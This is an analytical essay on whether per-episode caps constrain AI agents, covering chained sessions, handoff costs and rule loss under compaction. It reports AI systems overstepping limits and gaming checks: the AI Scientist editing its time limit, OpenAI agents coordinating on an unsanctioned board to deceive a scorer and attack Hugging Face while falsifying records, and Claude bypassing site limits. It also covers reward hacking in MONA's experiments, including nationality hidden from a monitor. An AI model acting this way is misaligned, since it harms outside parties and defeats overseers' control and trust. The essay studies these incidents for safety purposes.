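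In these products, one default determines whether the agent starts new work unprompted, and a separate one determines whether it must ask before it acts. A Dot starts unprompted but asks before it requests the refund. Mistral, a French developer, sets the second default strictly. Its agent, Work, stops for approval before it creates, changes, sends or deletes anything in an outside system, according to Mistral AI's *Safety and approvals*. Other developers are loosening theirs. OpenAI's coding agent Codex normally asks its user for permission often, but it has an optional mode in which a second agent reviews the requests. Sessions in that mode stop for a human about 200 times less often, according to *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026).

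The table sets out the first default for each product.

| Product or feature | What starts a run | If the user does nothing more | Who decides this |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, ordinary session | A message from the user | The agent stops at the end of the turn, or sooner if it needs permission | Anthropic sets the default, and the user can switch off permission requests |
| Claude Code, background session | The user | The agent works until it finishes or needs an answer | The user |
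| Claude Code, routine | A schedule, other software or a GitHub event | New runs keep starting | The customer sets the trigger |
| Managed Agents, scheduled deployment | A schedule | New sessions keep starting | The customer sets the schedule |
| ChatGPT Work, scheduled task | A timer or an event | New runs keep starting | The user sets up the task |
| Dots | A message from the user, or OpenAI's software | The Dot keeps looking for ways to help | OpenAI designs it that way, and individual users choose whether to set one up |
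| Muse | A request from the user | Muse waits for authorisation | Meta |

### When the operator only accepts a default

An ordinary Claude Code session ends when the user walks away, but scheduled work or a Dot continues. In those cases, the operator's silence is poor evidence that anyone has judged a particular run worth continuing. A customer who writes a schedule has at least made that judgment once, for a whole series of runs. Even that step can disappear on ChatGPT's Enterprise plan, for large organisations, where OpenAI's December announcement describes Dots as enabled by default. Ortiz reports that companies can try them at no extra cost until 13 January, when OpenAI will turn them on by default. An employee could then have an always-on agent available because an administrator did not object.

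The compiler project and Dots also differ in who pays for a longer run. The compiler project's operator paid for every session, but a Dots subscriber pays a monthly fee, so the cost of an extra hour of background work falls first on OpenAI. *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI at first offered Dots only on its $100-a-month plan because they need so much computation. The company opened them to $20 subscribers in December, after it had begun to send some tasks to cheaper models. OpenAI, which trains the model, was therefore also deciding how much unattended work it could afford to provide.

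Premise 2 still holds, because no model has evaded anything and people still make the decision. But those people now include product managers at the model developer, which weakens the argument against per-episode caps for the developer's own products. Anthropic can link the sessions of one Claude Code user, and OpenAI runs the software that wakes each Dot. Neither company needs to worry that a customer of these products will write a loop around its cap, because the company wrote the loop and can stop it. It may not want to, though, when it advertises work around the clock. The argument still applies in full to customers who write their own scaffolds and call the model through the API.

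A standing goal also leaves some of the decision to the model. OpenAI's software woke the Dot, and the user had given it access to the purchase record, but the model picked the television's price as the next thing to work on.

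## When the model does the chaining or exceeds a limit

A Dot that picks its own next job hasn't exceeded any limit, because OpenAI built it to pick its own jobs. Premise 3 claims only that models seldom extend their own runs past a limit. Stories about agents that "kept themselves going" can describe any of three situations, only one of which counts against the premise.

A model may *follow a chain* that people wrote. It is following the chain if the next episode would start without the model doing anything to cause it. Carlini's loop meets this test because it opened a new session regardless of what the last one had produced.

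A model may instead organise its own work by starting subagents or writing programs that call models. Further runs then start only because the model triggers them. The test is whether people gave the model the means to do this and whether the extra runs stay within the budget those people set.

A model *exceeds a limit* if its work goes past a boundary without the consent of whoever set it.

| | Follows a chain | Organises its own work | Exceeds a limit |
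|---|---|---|---|
| Who chose the goal? | The operator | The operator, though the model chooses the subtasks | Usually the operator, though the model may add aims of its own |
| Who permitted the extension? | Whoever wrote or started the chain | Whoever gave the model the tool for starting runs | Nobody |
| Did anyone state the limit? | Often there is only a spending limit | The scaffold may set a shared budget or a maximum depth | This has to be checked for each incident |

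The last question distinguishes disobedience from confusion. A model that changes a time limit nobody told it about may believe it is doing its job. The limit has still failed, but the fix may be to write a clearer instruction or put the limit in a better place.

The kind of limit the model exceeded also matters. Limits on tokens, steps and clock time restrict the length of a run. Others restrict the model's reach, for example by specifying which computers it may use and whom it may contact. Breaking these can do far more damage, but premise 3 isn't about them.

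### Programs that models write

In a simple scaffold, an agent that needs one column of a large table has to load the whole table into its context window, and the operator pays for every row. Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* (2026) recommends giving the model a tool that runs code instead. The model can then write a short program that fetches the table, keeps the column and passes it to the next tool. Only the program's output enters the context window. Anthropic writes that with this change, "the orchestration decision moves from the harness to the model."

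On BrowseComp, a test of web browsing, letting Claude Opus 4.6 filter its own tool outputs raised its accuracy from 45.3% to 61.6%. Adding runs by letting it start subagents helped much less, improving on the best single-agent runs by 2.8%.

Newer models are also better at deciding what to keep. With compaction, Sonnet 4.5 stayed at 43% on BrowseComp however large a budget Anthropic gave it, while Opus 4.5 reached 68% and Opus 4.6 reached 84% with the same set-up. In a Pokémon game where the model can save notes to a folder, Sonnet 3.5 had written 31 files after 14,000 steps, two of them nearly identical notes on caterpillar Pokémon, and was still in the second town. At the same point, Opus 4.6 had ten organised files, including one of lessons from its own failures, and had won three gym badges.

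This can change how much work a limit allows without breaking it. A program may contain a loop that makes hundreds of tool calls, but the scaffold receives it as a single command. If a cap of 100 steps counts commands, it allows far more work than a cap of 100 tool calls. Anthropic points out that the scaffold receives only a string of text, in the same form for every action, and suggests making sensitive actions separate tools, which the scaffold can recognise and hold for approval. A builder could treat starting another model run as one of those actions.

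### Sixty-five delegations

*Harness as a Language* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) takes this idea further with JAZ, a scaffold published in September that has one main command, `invoke`. It looks like an ordinary function, but a model writes the code to carry it out each time the program calls it.

That code can contain `invoke`, so any run can start further runs. The code can also use the model's instructions and the full record of its work as variables. A model that is running out of context can therefore pass the whole record to a new run by naming the variable, without summarising or copying anything.

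Li and colleagues tested JAZ on StuLife, a simulated university year of 1,284 tasks in a fixed order. A typical agent that works by writing code needs 3,000 to 5,000 model calls to complete it. Of the 939 graded tasks, 207 depend on something the agent learned more than 50 tasks earlier. All the scaffolds used the small model GPT-5.4 nano.

| Scaffold | Passed, tasks needing distant recall | Passed, all graded tasks | Cost per run |
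|---|---|---|---|
| JAZ | 72.5% | 74.1% | $16 |
| Same loop with subagents, but instructions and history not available as variables | 38.5% | 63.3% | $14 |
| Letta, a scaffold designed for long memory (two settings) | 61.5% and 66.6% | 71.0% and 72.8% | $45 and $94 |

In one JAZ run, the agent reached task 1,244 after 65 delegations, each to a new run inside the previous one. The task was an exam question about a fictional procedure from a lecture 291 tasks earlier. The agent searched the record in its inherited variables for the names in the question, found the lectures and answered correctly on its next turn. In the version without inherited variables, each agent had to copy its instructions into the next one's prompt. After several delegations, the instructions to search for lecture material and to keep a record were missing or badly degraded.

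The model wrote the code that started each of the 65 further runs, but it didn't decide on its own that the work should continue. When the context passed a certain size, the scaffold sent the agent a message telling it to delegate all the remaining work, with a code template to follow. If the agent tried to finish before attempting every task, the scaffold made it continue. This is close to a chain that people wrote, with the model filling in the details.

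A second experiment left more to the model. On AppWorld, a simulation of everyday phone and computer apps, a GPT-5.4 agent had to complete 417 tasks by sending them to GPT-5.4 nano subagents and improving its instructions as results came in. The prompt described this approach but gave no code examples. The main agent chose how many tasks to send at once, read selected failures and rewrote its subagents' prompts in all six runs. In five, it also wrote new tools for them. It completed 74.2% of tasks, compared with 71.1% for the version without the variables, a difference that could be due to chance.

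JAZ's users can set one spending limit for a run and everything it starts, and can also limit the number of steps or the depth of delegation. Li and colleagues capped the depth at two on AppWorld. However, a cap that counted each `invoke` separately would have started from zero 65 times in the StuLife run, even with the model doing only what it was told to do.

### The AI Scientist's time limit

The best-known story of a model giving itself more time is from August 2024. Sakana AI, a Tokyo company, had built the AI Scientist, a system that used language models to propose machine learning experiments, run them and write papers about the results. The company announced that the system sometimes did unexpected things to raise its chance of success, "such as modifying and launching its own execution script".

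Slashdot's *Research AI Model Unexpectedly Modified Its Own Code To Extend Runtime* reproduces the company's account of two cases. In one, the system edited a script to call itself, and the script kept doing so until a person intervened. In the other, experiments ran past a time limit, and the system tried to extend the limit instead of making its code faster.

Sakana chose the goal and imposed the time limit, but probably no one told the model to leave the limit alone. The model's job was to edit an experiment script, and the limit appears to have been inside that script. The prompts Sakana later released don't mention a time limit, but in the released version the limit is in the outer program, which the model isn't asked to edit. The earlier code may have included a warning that is now lost.

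The self-launching script also looks like a misunderstanding. The prompt told the model that "we" would run a command after each change, meaning that other software would do it. The model seems to have concluded that its own code should contain the command. Its stated reason was to make sure the next experiment started automatically.

In both cases, the model tried to extend an experiment, which is a single step in the agent's work. The endless script started more copies of an ordinary program, not more runs of the model. The time-limit edit is still the closest of these incidents to what premise 3 says is rare, because the model reached a limit on length and tried to change it. But it is weak evidence that models defy limits they know about.

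### The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face

A much more serious incident began on 7 July 2026, when OpenAI started running agents on ExploitGym, a cybersecurity test. Each agent had to use one specified flaw to break into a test program and retrieve a hidden piece of data. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that OpenAI's researchers launched tens of thousands of agents with differing budgets, and that many ran for several days. About 95% of the agents later involved in the attack used a research model that OpenAI called "highly persistent", and the rest used GPT-5.6 Sol.

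OpenAI meant the agents to work in isolation, but roughly 1,200 of them used a shared, unsanctioned message board to post more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week. About 700 later took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data, and gained access to private records there.

The trouble started with tasks that were impossible to solve. ExploitGym estimates that 30% to 40% of its target programs can't be broken into through the specified flaw. Agents stuck with such tasks looked for ways to cheat, and soon worked together to deceive the program that would score them. They believed it would check how they had obtained the data, but OpenAI hadn't switched on any such check. The agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked.

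METR had AI analysts classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. Of these, 97 had getting information about the scorer, or access to it, as a motive, and 21 expressed a wish to help their peers. METR didn't have time to check these classifications carefully. The agents often recognised that the attack was outside their task. One wrote that the user "only authorizes target server", not Hugging Face's infrastructure. Only three to six agents considered alerting a person, and none did.

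OpenAI chose the original goal, and the agents added the goal of deceiving the scorer. Nobody permitted the message board or the attack. The instructions clearly limited each agent to the specified flaw, so unlike the AI Scientist's case, this was not a misunderstanding.

Even so, METR describes no agent that increased its own budget. OpenAI's staff had started the multi-day runs and decided how long each could last. The agents did, without permission, extend their access to other systems and their cooperation with one another.

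However, that cooperation let work continue after an agent's budget ran out. About ten hours after the board began, an agent joined with the same task as the board's founder and much more budget left. The founder sent it a file of findings and unfinished projects so it could take over the research. The newcomer later directed hundreds of agents. Other agents near the end of their budgets volunteered for experiments that could ruin their own task, so that agents with more time could use the results.

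This was a handoff like the ones described earlier in the compiler project, except that no person or scaffold builder had arranged it. No agent needed to exceed its own budget, because together they could draw on the budgets OpenAI had given all of them. METR judges that together the agents reached milestones that even a very long-lived agent of similar ability probably couldn't have reached alone.

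The attack lost most of its force early on 12 July, when many of the agents, including all the main coordinators, stopped at about the same time. METR thinks an outside process probably ended their runs. So ending episodes did slow the attack when a large share of them ended together. The board remained, and after 13 July a later group of agents found it and adopted some of the first group's conventions.

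This incident is consistent with premise 3 as worded, but it weakens premise 2. People built and launched every run, but they didn't build the chain that connected the runs. One researcher told METR that the agents had learned in training to collaborate in certain cases, which may explain why they took assignments from strangers so readily. If so, OpenAI also contributed to the cooperation, though unintentionally.

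### Incidents at Anthropic

The incidents Anthropic disclosed in October were milder and also concerned access. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) sorts them into four groups. Claude used a flaw in a server's software to run commands on it, submitted sensitive forms on real websites when it should not have, accessed restricted data, and got around limits in its web-fetching tool. Some of the sites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic says the cases it has found had minimal real-world impact.

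None of the four groups involves Claude giving itself more time or tokens. The limit on the fetching tool comes closest, because it restricted something the agent could do during a run, but getting around it gave Claude more to read, not more time to work. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Anthropic responded by cutting off live web access for its internal evaluations.

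In one earlier test, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking challenge with internet access deliberately left on and the usual cybersecurity safeguards off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people or organisations in nine of 43 runs (21%). With so few runs, the true rate for this test could plausibly be anywhere from 11% to 35%. The figure measures how often the model acted beyond the scope of the test, not how often runs lasted too long, and it is weak evidence of how Claude behaves in everyday tasks such as tidying a spreadsheet.

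### What investigators searched for

The searches that found these incidents were mostly for problems with access, so they can't support the conclusion that models break limits on access but respect limits on length.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) shows how a search can miss incidents. After an earlier set of break-ins during cybersecurity tests, the company scanned about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. That scan missed a group of transcripts that contained a fourth. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts from many kinds of tests and training, as well as subagent logs. A first pass flagged 9.2 million transcripts for signs of internet access. Claude reviewed those and found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

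The figure of four in 481 million doesn't measure how often models disobey, since many of those runs may have had no internet access to misuse. The first stage could also have missed a model that started an extra run inside its own test environment. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes live monitoring with a similar focus. It looks for attempts to probe or escape a test environment and for unexpected internet access. When it detects either, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person.

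METR's investigation had the same gap. It ran twelve automated searches over about 1,300 transcripts for behaviour such as deceiving people, helping other agents and tampering with records. None was for agents that enlarged their budgets. METR might well have noticed agents doing this anyway, since they constantly discussed their remaining budgets, but it relied heavily on AI analysts that it found unreliable. The transcripts were also imperfect, because agents had falsified the record of at least one action in about 7% of them, though every case METR found was a small test.

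The transcripts also came almost entirely from agents that had used the message board, so they can't show how an average agent behaves. The 1,200 agents on the board were 6% of the total if OpenAI launched 20,000, and a smaller share if it launched more. Over 90% of the 533 agents established on the board before the attack joined in. The same models thus behaved very differently depending on whether they had found the board, so a rate measured in one setting may be almost useless for predicting behavior in another.

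All these incidents come from tests, research systems or companies' internal use. Cybersecurity tests require a model to get past barriers and reward it for persisting. Developers also examine their own tests far more closely than they can examine customers' work. Nobody has published how often models exceed length limits in ordinary use.

Ordinary use offers some indirect support for premise 3, because builders often find that models stop too early. GPT-5 in Codex, Sonnet 4.5 and a Salesforce worker session all stopped before their work was done, and Li and colleagues needed software to keep their agents going. But these models could have continued, so the cases don't show what a model does when a limit is about to stop it and it would otherwise continue. Developers are also now training models to persist for longer.

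### What would make premise 3 false

The premise is about frequency, so a test of it depends on which runs are counted. Most turns in Claude Code are too short to come near a limit, and counting them would make any model look obedient. The test should count only runs in which an agent has been told of a limit on the run's length, is about to reach it with its task unfinished, and has some way to get past it. The premise would be false if, in a substantial share of those runs across ordinary kinds of work, the agent obtained more time, steps or tokens, or started another run, without permission.

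A developer could test whether the AI Scientist was confused or defiant by giving agents tasks slightly too long for their limits and telling only half of them that the limit is a rule. The AI Scientist's behaviour would look like confusion if only the agents who weren't told tried to change the limit, and like defiance if both groups did.

Finding no overruns is weak evidence that models respect the limit unless the test includes many runs. If models exceed the limit at a rate *r*, the chance of seeing no case in *N* independent runs is (1 − *r*)ᴺ, which falls to 5% when *r* is about 3/*N*. So 300 runs without an overrun would show only that the rate is probably below 1%. Ruling out a rate of one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 runs. If agents reached their caps a million times a day, even that rate would produce 100 overruns daily.

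A test of single agents would also miss what happened in July, when work continued past an agent's budget although no agent was seen to extend its own budget. If premise 3 also covers unauthorised handoffs, it is harder to defend. Several researchers told METR that the models involved had tended to create improvised message boards since at least May, and similar boards have appeared in incidents with other companies' agents. Nobody knows how often agents use these boards to pass on unfinished work.

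## What a per-episode cap bounds and what it leaves open

Even if chains work, people run them, and no model ever exceeds a limit, a per-episode cap could still make a project too slow and expensive for anyone to finish. This depends mainly on how large the cap is compared with the work each handoff takes.

### The price of shorter episodes

Let *L* be the most tokens an agent may write in one episode. Let *h* be the number it spends on the handoff, which means finding out where the project stands at the start and writing notes at the end. That leaves *L* − *h* tokens for useful work. If the project needs *W* tokens of useful work, the chain takes

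*N* = *W* / (*L* − *h*)

episodes, and the agents write a total of

*T* = *W* · *L* / (*L* − *h*)

tokens.

In the compiler project, the average session produced 70,000 tokens. Carlini says each new agent spent significant time getting its bearings but gives no figure. If each handoff took 10,000 tokens, the useful work in 2,000 sessions came to 120 million tokens. The table shows what the same work would take under different caps if every session reached its cap.

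| Cap per session | Sessions needed | Total tokens written | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70,000 | 2,000 | 140 million | – |
| 35,000 | 4,800 | 168 million | 20% |
| 20,000 | 12,000 | 240 million | 71% |
| 15,000 | 24,000 | 360 million | 157% |
| 11,000 | 120,000 | 1.32 billion | 843% |

Halving the cap would barely inconvenience the operator. If the bill rose in proportion, the $20,000 project would cost $24,000, and 20 agents instead of 16 could still finish it in two weeks. A 15,000-token cap would raise the bill to about $51,000. Even that might not deter a company, since Carlini thought $20,000 was a fraction of what it would have cost to write the compiler himself.

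The bill might rise by less than this, because the formula leaves out the text that agents read. Each model call usually includes the whole conversation so far, so in a longer episode the model rereads more old text for every new token it writes. The compiler agents read about 14 tokens for each one they wrote. Shorter sessions would reduce the rereading, although agents would have to reopen the project's files in each new session.

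The total rises steeply only when the cap gets close to *h*, and a cap that low would also hurt people who don't run chains. Under a 15,000-token cap, an agent given a single programming job the size of an average compiler session would stop about a fifth of the way through. The developer therefore has little room to set a cap that slows a chain much without making the product much less useful.

The formula treats *h* as fixed, but Carlini found that agents needed more time to orient themselves on large projects. If the handoff took 20,000 tokens, halving the cap from 70,000 to 35,000 would raise the total by 67% instead of 20%. Scaffold builders can also remove much of a cap's effect without changing the model, by organising notes better to reduce *h*. With *h* at 5,000 tokens, the project would need 180 million tokens under the 15,000-token cap, half the figure in the table.

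The formula also assumes that the work divides into pieces of any size. Suppose that fixing one bug takes 30,000 tokens of connected reasoning that can't be carried over in notes. Under a 35,000-token cap with a 10,000-token handoff, each episode has only 25,000 tokens for the bug, so every attempt fails. A cap therefore bounds the largest indivisible piece of work, which can't exceed *L* − *h*. One piece that is too large can hold back a whole project, though an engineer may find a way to split it, as Carlini did with the Linux kernel.

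### What the developer can see

A developer can enforce *L* only if it can tell when an episode begins and ends. Anthropic can follow a piece of work from start to finish in Claude Code, its own product. When customers call the model from their own scaffolds, the company receives separate requests and has "no reliable way" to group them into sessions. Its February study of agent autonomy therefore examined nearly a million tool calls from the public API individually. Anthropic also can't see what customers do with the results, so a human may later review the work of an agent that looks unsupervised.

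A developer should be able to group some of an episode's requests by their overlapping text, because a typical request repeats the conversation so far and adds a little to it. But a context reset ends the overlap and compaction removes much of it, so the developer might mistake the rest of the episode for a new one and restart the count.

Carlini's loop sent the same instruction file every time, which would be a clue that the sessions belonged together. But a company may also open thousands of unrelated customer conversations with the same instructions, and a builder who wanted to hide a chain could reword the file each time.

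On the API, the model developer can enforce a limit on a single call with certainty, but it can only estimate the length of an episode and may not notice a chain. Anthropic wants the industry to develop ways to link requests without compromising customers' privacy. Limits on an account's total use don't require linking requests, because the developer only has to count tokens.

### What caps do well

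The clearest benefit of a cap is stopping an agent that has got stuck, as Auto-GPT often did. The operator then knows the most that one such run can cost. This benefit is lost if the scaffold starts the same run again with the same notes, as an endless loop like Carlini's would.

The cap must also cover any subagents. If each had its own full allowance, several thousand subagents could together use several thousand times the cap. A practitioner interviewed for *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (2026), a study of software engineering (SE) agents, described an agent that started several thousand subagents. They overflowed their context windows, lost their instructions and deleted the user's home directory. This is one brief anecdote, apparently about somebody else's computer.

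A cap can also limit the damage an agent does before anyone checks its work. An agent that mislabels 1,000 customer records an hour can mislabel 4,000 under a four-hour cap but only 1,000 under a one-hour cap, if someone checks the records after each episode and catches the mistake. Caps help most with harm that is gradual and reversible. They give no protection against an agent that emails a confidential file in its first minute. In Anthropic's sample of API tool calls, only 0.8% of actions appeared irreversible, which favours caps, but that is still about 8,000 actions.

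Ending an episode clears the agent's context, including any bad plan it has formed. But later agents can pick up earlier agents' habits from shared files, as they did from the message board in the July attack on Hugging Face. A fresh start works only if the operator controls what the next agent can read.

Files make an agent's work easier to inspect. During an episode, evidence of what an agent knows and intends may be scattered over a transcript of tens of thousands of tokens. At the end, a chained agent has to put what matters into notes, and a person can read two pages of them in a few minutes. This only helps if someone reads the notes and they are complete and honest, which some of the agents' records in the July incident were not.

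The end of an episode is also a natural point for a person to decide whether the work should continue, provided the next episode waits for the answer. In the compiler project it didn't wait. In the Salesforce campaign, the clock woke the driver about 26 times for every daily visit by a person. Waiting for approval each time would have made both projects much slower. At five minutes per handoff, reviewing the compiler project would have taken about 167 hours, and halving the cap would have raised that to 400 hours. A reviewer with so much to read would probably start to skim.

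Anthropic advises against rules that require a person to approve every action, because they cause friction without necessarily making anyone safer. It thinks oversight depends on whether a person can notice trouble and step in. The same objection applies to requiring approval of every episode when episodes are short, but it is much weaker when a person reviews a day's work at a time.

Finally, caps limit people who use an agent without adding their own scaffolding. Someone who can't write a loop to restart a capped agent, including someone who might want to misuse it, can't leave it working all night unless the product offers scheduling or they get a loop elsewhere. They could, for example, ask a coding agent to write one. The cap would still limit people who never think of trying to get around it, which may be most users.

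### Rules that disappear between episodes

A shorter cap means more handoffs, and an instruction can be lost at each one. The loss matters most when the instruction is a prohibition, because the agent can carry on smoothly and do the forbidden thing, whereas losing track of what it was building usually makes the work stop or go visibly wrong.

Chen designed the *Governance Decay* experiments to isolate this effect. At the start of a simulated session, the agent received a rule, such as never sending email outside the company. It then did a long stretch of harmless work. At the end, someone asked for something the rule forbade, and the agent had to respond with a single action, such as sending an email or making a purchase. Software checked whether the action broke the rule, for instance by looking for an outside address among the recipients.

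Chen used nine tasks and repeated each three times with seven models, which gave 189 runs for each condition:

| What the agent had in its context | Runs that broke the rule |
|---|---|
| No rule at any point | 47% |
| The full history, including the rule | 0% |
| A summary of the history | 30% |
| A summary, plus the exact text of the rule | 0% |

Individual models differed widely from the average. With only a summary, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi K2.5 broke the rule in 59% of runs, and GLM-5.1 never did. DeepSeek broke the rule more often with the summary than when it had never received the rule (37%). Chen suggests that the summary made the pending task look normal while leaving out the reason to refuse it.

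Further tests traced the problem to the summaries. Across the five models first tested, agents broke the rule in none of the 90 runs where the summary had kept it and in 38% of the 315 where the summary had dropped it. When Chen swapped summaries between models, GLM-5.1 broke the rule in 53% of runs with DeepSeek's summaries, compared with 7% with its own. An agent's good behaviour in one scaffold may therefore depend on which model writes the summaries.

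Five of the nine rules were arbitrary company policies, such as a $100 spending limit. Summarising raised the violation rate for these by 50 percentage points, but for common safety norms by only 6 points. No agent disclosed a customer's social security number, with or without a summary, presumably because the models had already learned in training to refuse. The rules most at risk are those an operator adds for a particular job, since the model has no other source for them.

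The experiment was harsh in some ways. The summaries were very short, and every session ended with a request that broke the rule, which most real sessions never include. When Chen allowed 300 words, summaries kept the rule 88% of the time and violations fell to 7%. At 15 words, they kept it 23% of the time and violations rose to 28%. Repeated compaction had a larger effect, and after four rounds agents broke the rule in 78% of runs.

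In *The Compaction Cliff in Long-Running AI Agent Memory*, Zerhoudi, Mitrović and Granitzer (2026) measured the loss on 20 sets of instructions that programmers had written for their agents. They compressed the instructions repeatedly with the prompt Claude Code uses for compaction, halving the length each round. About 53% of the safety rules survived the first round and 10% survived five. By then the text was about 3% of its original length, so a large loss was unavoidable unless the rules took priority over everything else.

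They also studied scaffolds that divide a long set of instructions among several workers. When they cut 200 sets into pieces by length, at least one piece lost a rule governing its contents in 93% of the sets. Copying each rule into every piece that needed it solved this but used 14.5% more tokens on average. Those tokens are part of *h* in the cap formula.

A rule can also stop working as a constraint after a handoff, even if the handoff note still mentions it. *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied office tasks in which one agent had correctly found a reason to stop, such as a missing security approval. A second step turned that finding into a note or plan, and another agent acted on it. In one case the note mentioned the missing approval but called it a formality, and the agent that received the note asked to send the file.

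When the note carried the original finding unchanged, the third agent never chose a forbidden action. After several rounds of compression, 97.2% of the notes no longer worked as a barrier, and the agent chose a forbidden action in 31.9% of cases. Notes that left the problem for someone else to settle later led to a forbidden action in 60.8% of cases, even though fewer of them (76.7%) had stopped working as a barrier. These rates are weak evidence about ordinary handoffs, because Sun and colleagues chose the kinds of note to test and told the third agent not to treat mere caveats as a reason to stop.

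The repair tests are more informative because they reused the same damaged notes. Adding the full original finding cut forbidden actions from 85.2% to zero. In a separate comparison, an explicit stop label was enough on its own, but the rate of forbidden actions was still 73.4% when the notes named the missing approval without the label. A good handoff therefore has to state what the next agent may not do, as well as which facts are still unsettled.

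A short episode need not cause any of these losses. In *The Missing Boundary*, Ying, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave five models ordinary office and technical tasks in which an unauthorised shortcut was available but a permitted route also worked. No agent overstepped the limits on its authority when the summary kept them, but agents did so in 87% of runs when the researchers deliberately left them out. That figure measures how harmful an omission is, not how often real scaffolds make one.

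Resets can lose a rule, but they can also protect it better than one long episode does. Suppose each handoff has a 1% chance of dropping a rule, and nothing restores it. Each of the 16 compiler agents ran about 125 sessions in a row, so the rule would reach the last session 28% of the time. With half the cap and 300 sessions in a row, the figure would be 5%. But Carlini's loop gave every session the same instruction file, so a rule in that file would have reached all of them word for word. In one long episode, a prohibition may weaken as more text follows it. Chen cites work by Gamage that found this even where nothing had deleted the rule.

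The effect of compaction on a rule therefore depends on where the rule is kept. In Chen's tests, compaction did not weaken a rule in the system message, which scaffolds normally preserve. The same rule was violated 33 to 50 percentage points more often when it was in a user's message, a memory entry or tool output. A rule that comes up halfway through a project, such as a customer's request to leave one database alone, usually starts in one of these less reliable places.

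Chen's remedy has the scaffold store such rules separately and add them to the context after every compaction. This took about 47 tokens per compaction, a trivial addition to *h*. It doesn't protect against someone who impersonates the operator and says the rule no longer applies. This attack still worked in 10% of runs after Chen had told the agent to ignore such announcements. *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* recommends enforcing the most important rules outside the prompt, where a handoff can't erase them, by using restricted permissions, isolated environments and software that intercepts dangerous commands.

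### Bounded systems and short-sighted training

The hope that short, limited tasks make AI safer is older than today's agents. In the 2019 report *Reframing superintelligence*, Eric Drexler objected to picturing advanced AI as a single mind that pursues its own goals, and proposed thinking about AI services instead. The reference page *AI Services (CAIS)* defines a service as a system that delivers bounded results for some task, using bounded resources in bounded time, and contrasts it with an agent that pursues open-ended goals indefinitely. The transcript of Drexler's 2018 EA Global talk, also titled *Reframing superintelligence*, describes existing AI in much the same terms.

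A capped episode fits that definition of a service quite well. But Drexler never expected the bounds on each service to keep the whole system weak. He proposed that many services together could eventually automate a very wide range of human work, including AI research. Any safety benefit had to come from how people combined the services and from the absence of a single system with open-ended goals. Each session of Carlini's loop meets the definition, but the loop as a whole comes close to the open-ended agent Drexler wanted to avoid, because the model is told to keep going until the result is perfect and the script never stops.

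Factored cognition, an idea associated with the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, relies even more directly on combining answers. The idea is that people or models might be able to solve a hard problem by splitting it into small questions, and splitting those again, until a worker who knows nothing about the wider problem can answer each one in a few minutes. The nonprofit Ought was running experiments on this by 2018.

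If factored cognition works for every kind of problem, a time limit on each worker does little to limit the whole system. A thousand days contain 144,000 ten-minute periods, and a well-organised chain of that many workers could do what one worker does in a thousand days of thought. The cap restricts what the system can do only on problems that can't be split up this way. For the rest, safety has to come from each worker answering its own question honestly and from people being able to follow how the answers fit together.

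*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) proposed a different kind of limit, which applies to training. In reinforcement learning, a model may earn a high reward in ways its designers would not want, which is known as reward hacking. Some of these hacks take several steps, with an early step that leads to reward only later. The Google DeepMind team wanted to remove the incentive for such plans even when no human can recognise them.

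Ordinary reinforcement learning trains an agent to choose the action at step *i* that maximises

*r*ᵢ + γ*r*ᵢ₊₁ + γ²*r*ᵢ₊₂ + …

where *r* is the reward at each step and γ, a number up to 1, sets how much later rewards count. MONA, which stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", drops all the later terms. The agent instead maximises

*r*ᵢ + *A*ᵢ

where *A*ᵢ is an overseer's judgement of how useful the action will be for the rest of the task. The overseer makes that judgement without seeing what the action led to. Farquhar and colleagues prove that such an agent has no incentive, within this objective, to control any later state or reward. It still has an incentive to mislead the overseer about the current action.

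They compared the two methods in three settings. In the first, a Gemini model wrote tests for a programming problem and then a program, and its reward depended on the program passing those tests. With ordinary training, the model learned to write correct but trivial tests, such as tests that all had the same answer, and then a poor program that passed them. With MONA, it earned less reward but did better on proper tests it had never seen.

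The second setting was effectively a handoff. The model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then approved or rejected the loan from the rewritten text alone. The researchers had built the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer, and a monitor penalised any mention of it. Under ordinary training, the model learned to convey nationality through tone, describing the same finances favourably for a Welsh applicant and doubtfully for an English one. The monitor almost never penalised this. With MONA, nationality made no difference to the decisions. The result under ordinary training is a reason for caution about relying on readable handoff files, since they may carry signals that reviewers miss.

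The third setting was a simple grid where an agent had to push one box into a hole. A camera ended the episode when it saw a box go in. Agents that planned far enough ahead learned to block the camera with one box so they could score with both, while the MONA agent pushed in a single box as intended.

MONA doesn't limit how long an agent runs. Farquhar and colleagues point out that a model trained one step at a time can still act coherently over many steps, much as a model trained to predict the next word can write a whole paragraph. A MONA-trained model in Carlini's loop might therefore spend two weeks on a compiler, or on malicious software if the operator asked for it and the model didn't refuse.

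Chaining episodes gets around the limit on run length but not the limit on training. Every episode in the chain uses the same model, already shaped by what training did and did not reward. If that model never learned to sacrifice one step for a hidden gain in a later one, calling it 2,000 times from a script won't teach it to. An outside scaffold builder can't easily change this without training the model further.

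MONA removes one incentive to scheme across steps, but a model could still pick up long-term aims from other parts of its training. MONA also doesn't prevent hacks that fit into a single step, so Farquhar and colleagues advise making each step too small for the agent to do unacceptable harm in it. The method also depends on keeping results out of the overseer's judgement. When Farquhar and colleagues based approval in the loan task on the decisions of a fixed copy of the model, hidden signals about nationality returned. A scaffold that runs many chains and keeps those with the best final scores might bring back some of the same pressure, even if the model's original training was short-sighted.

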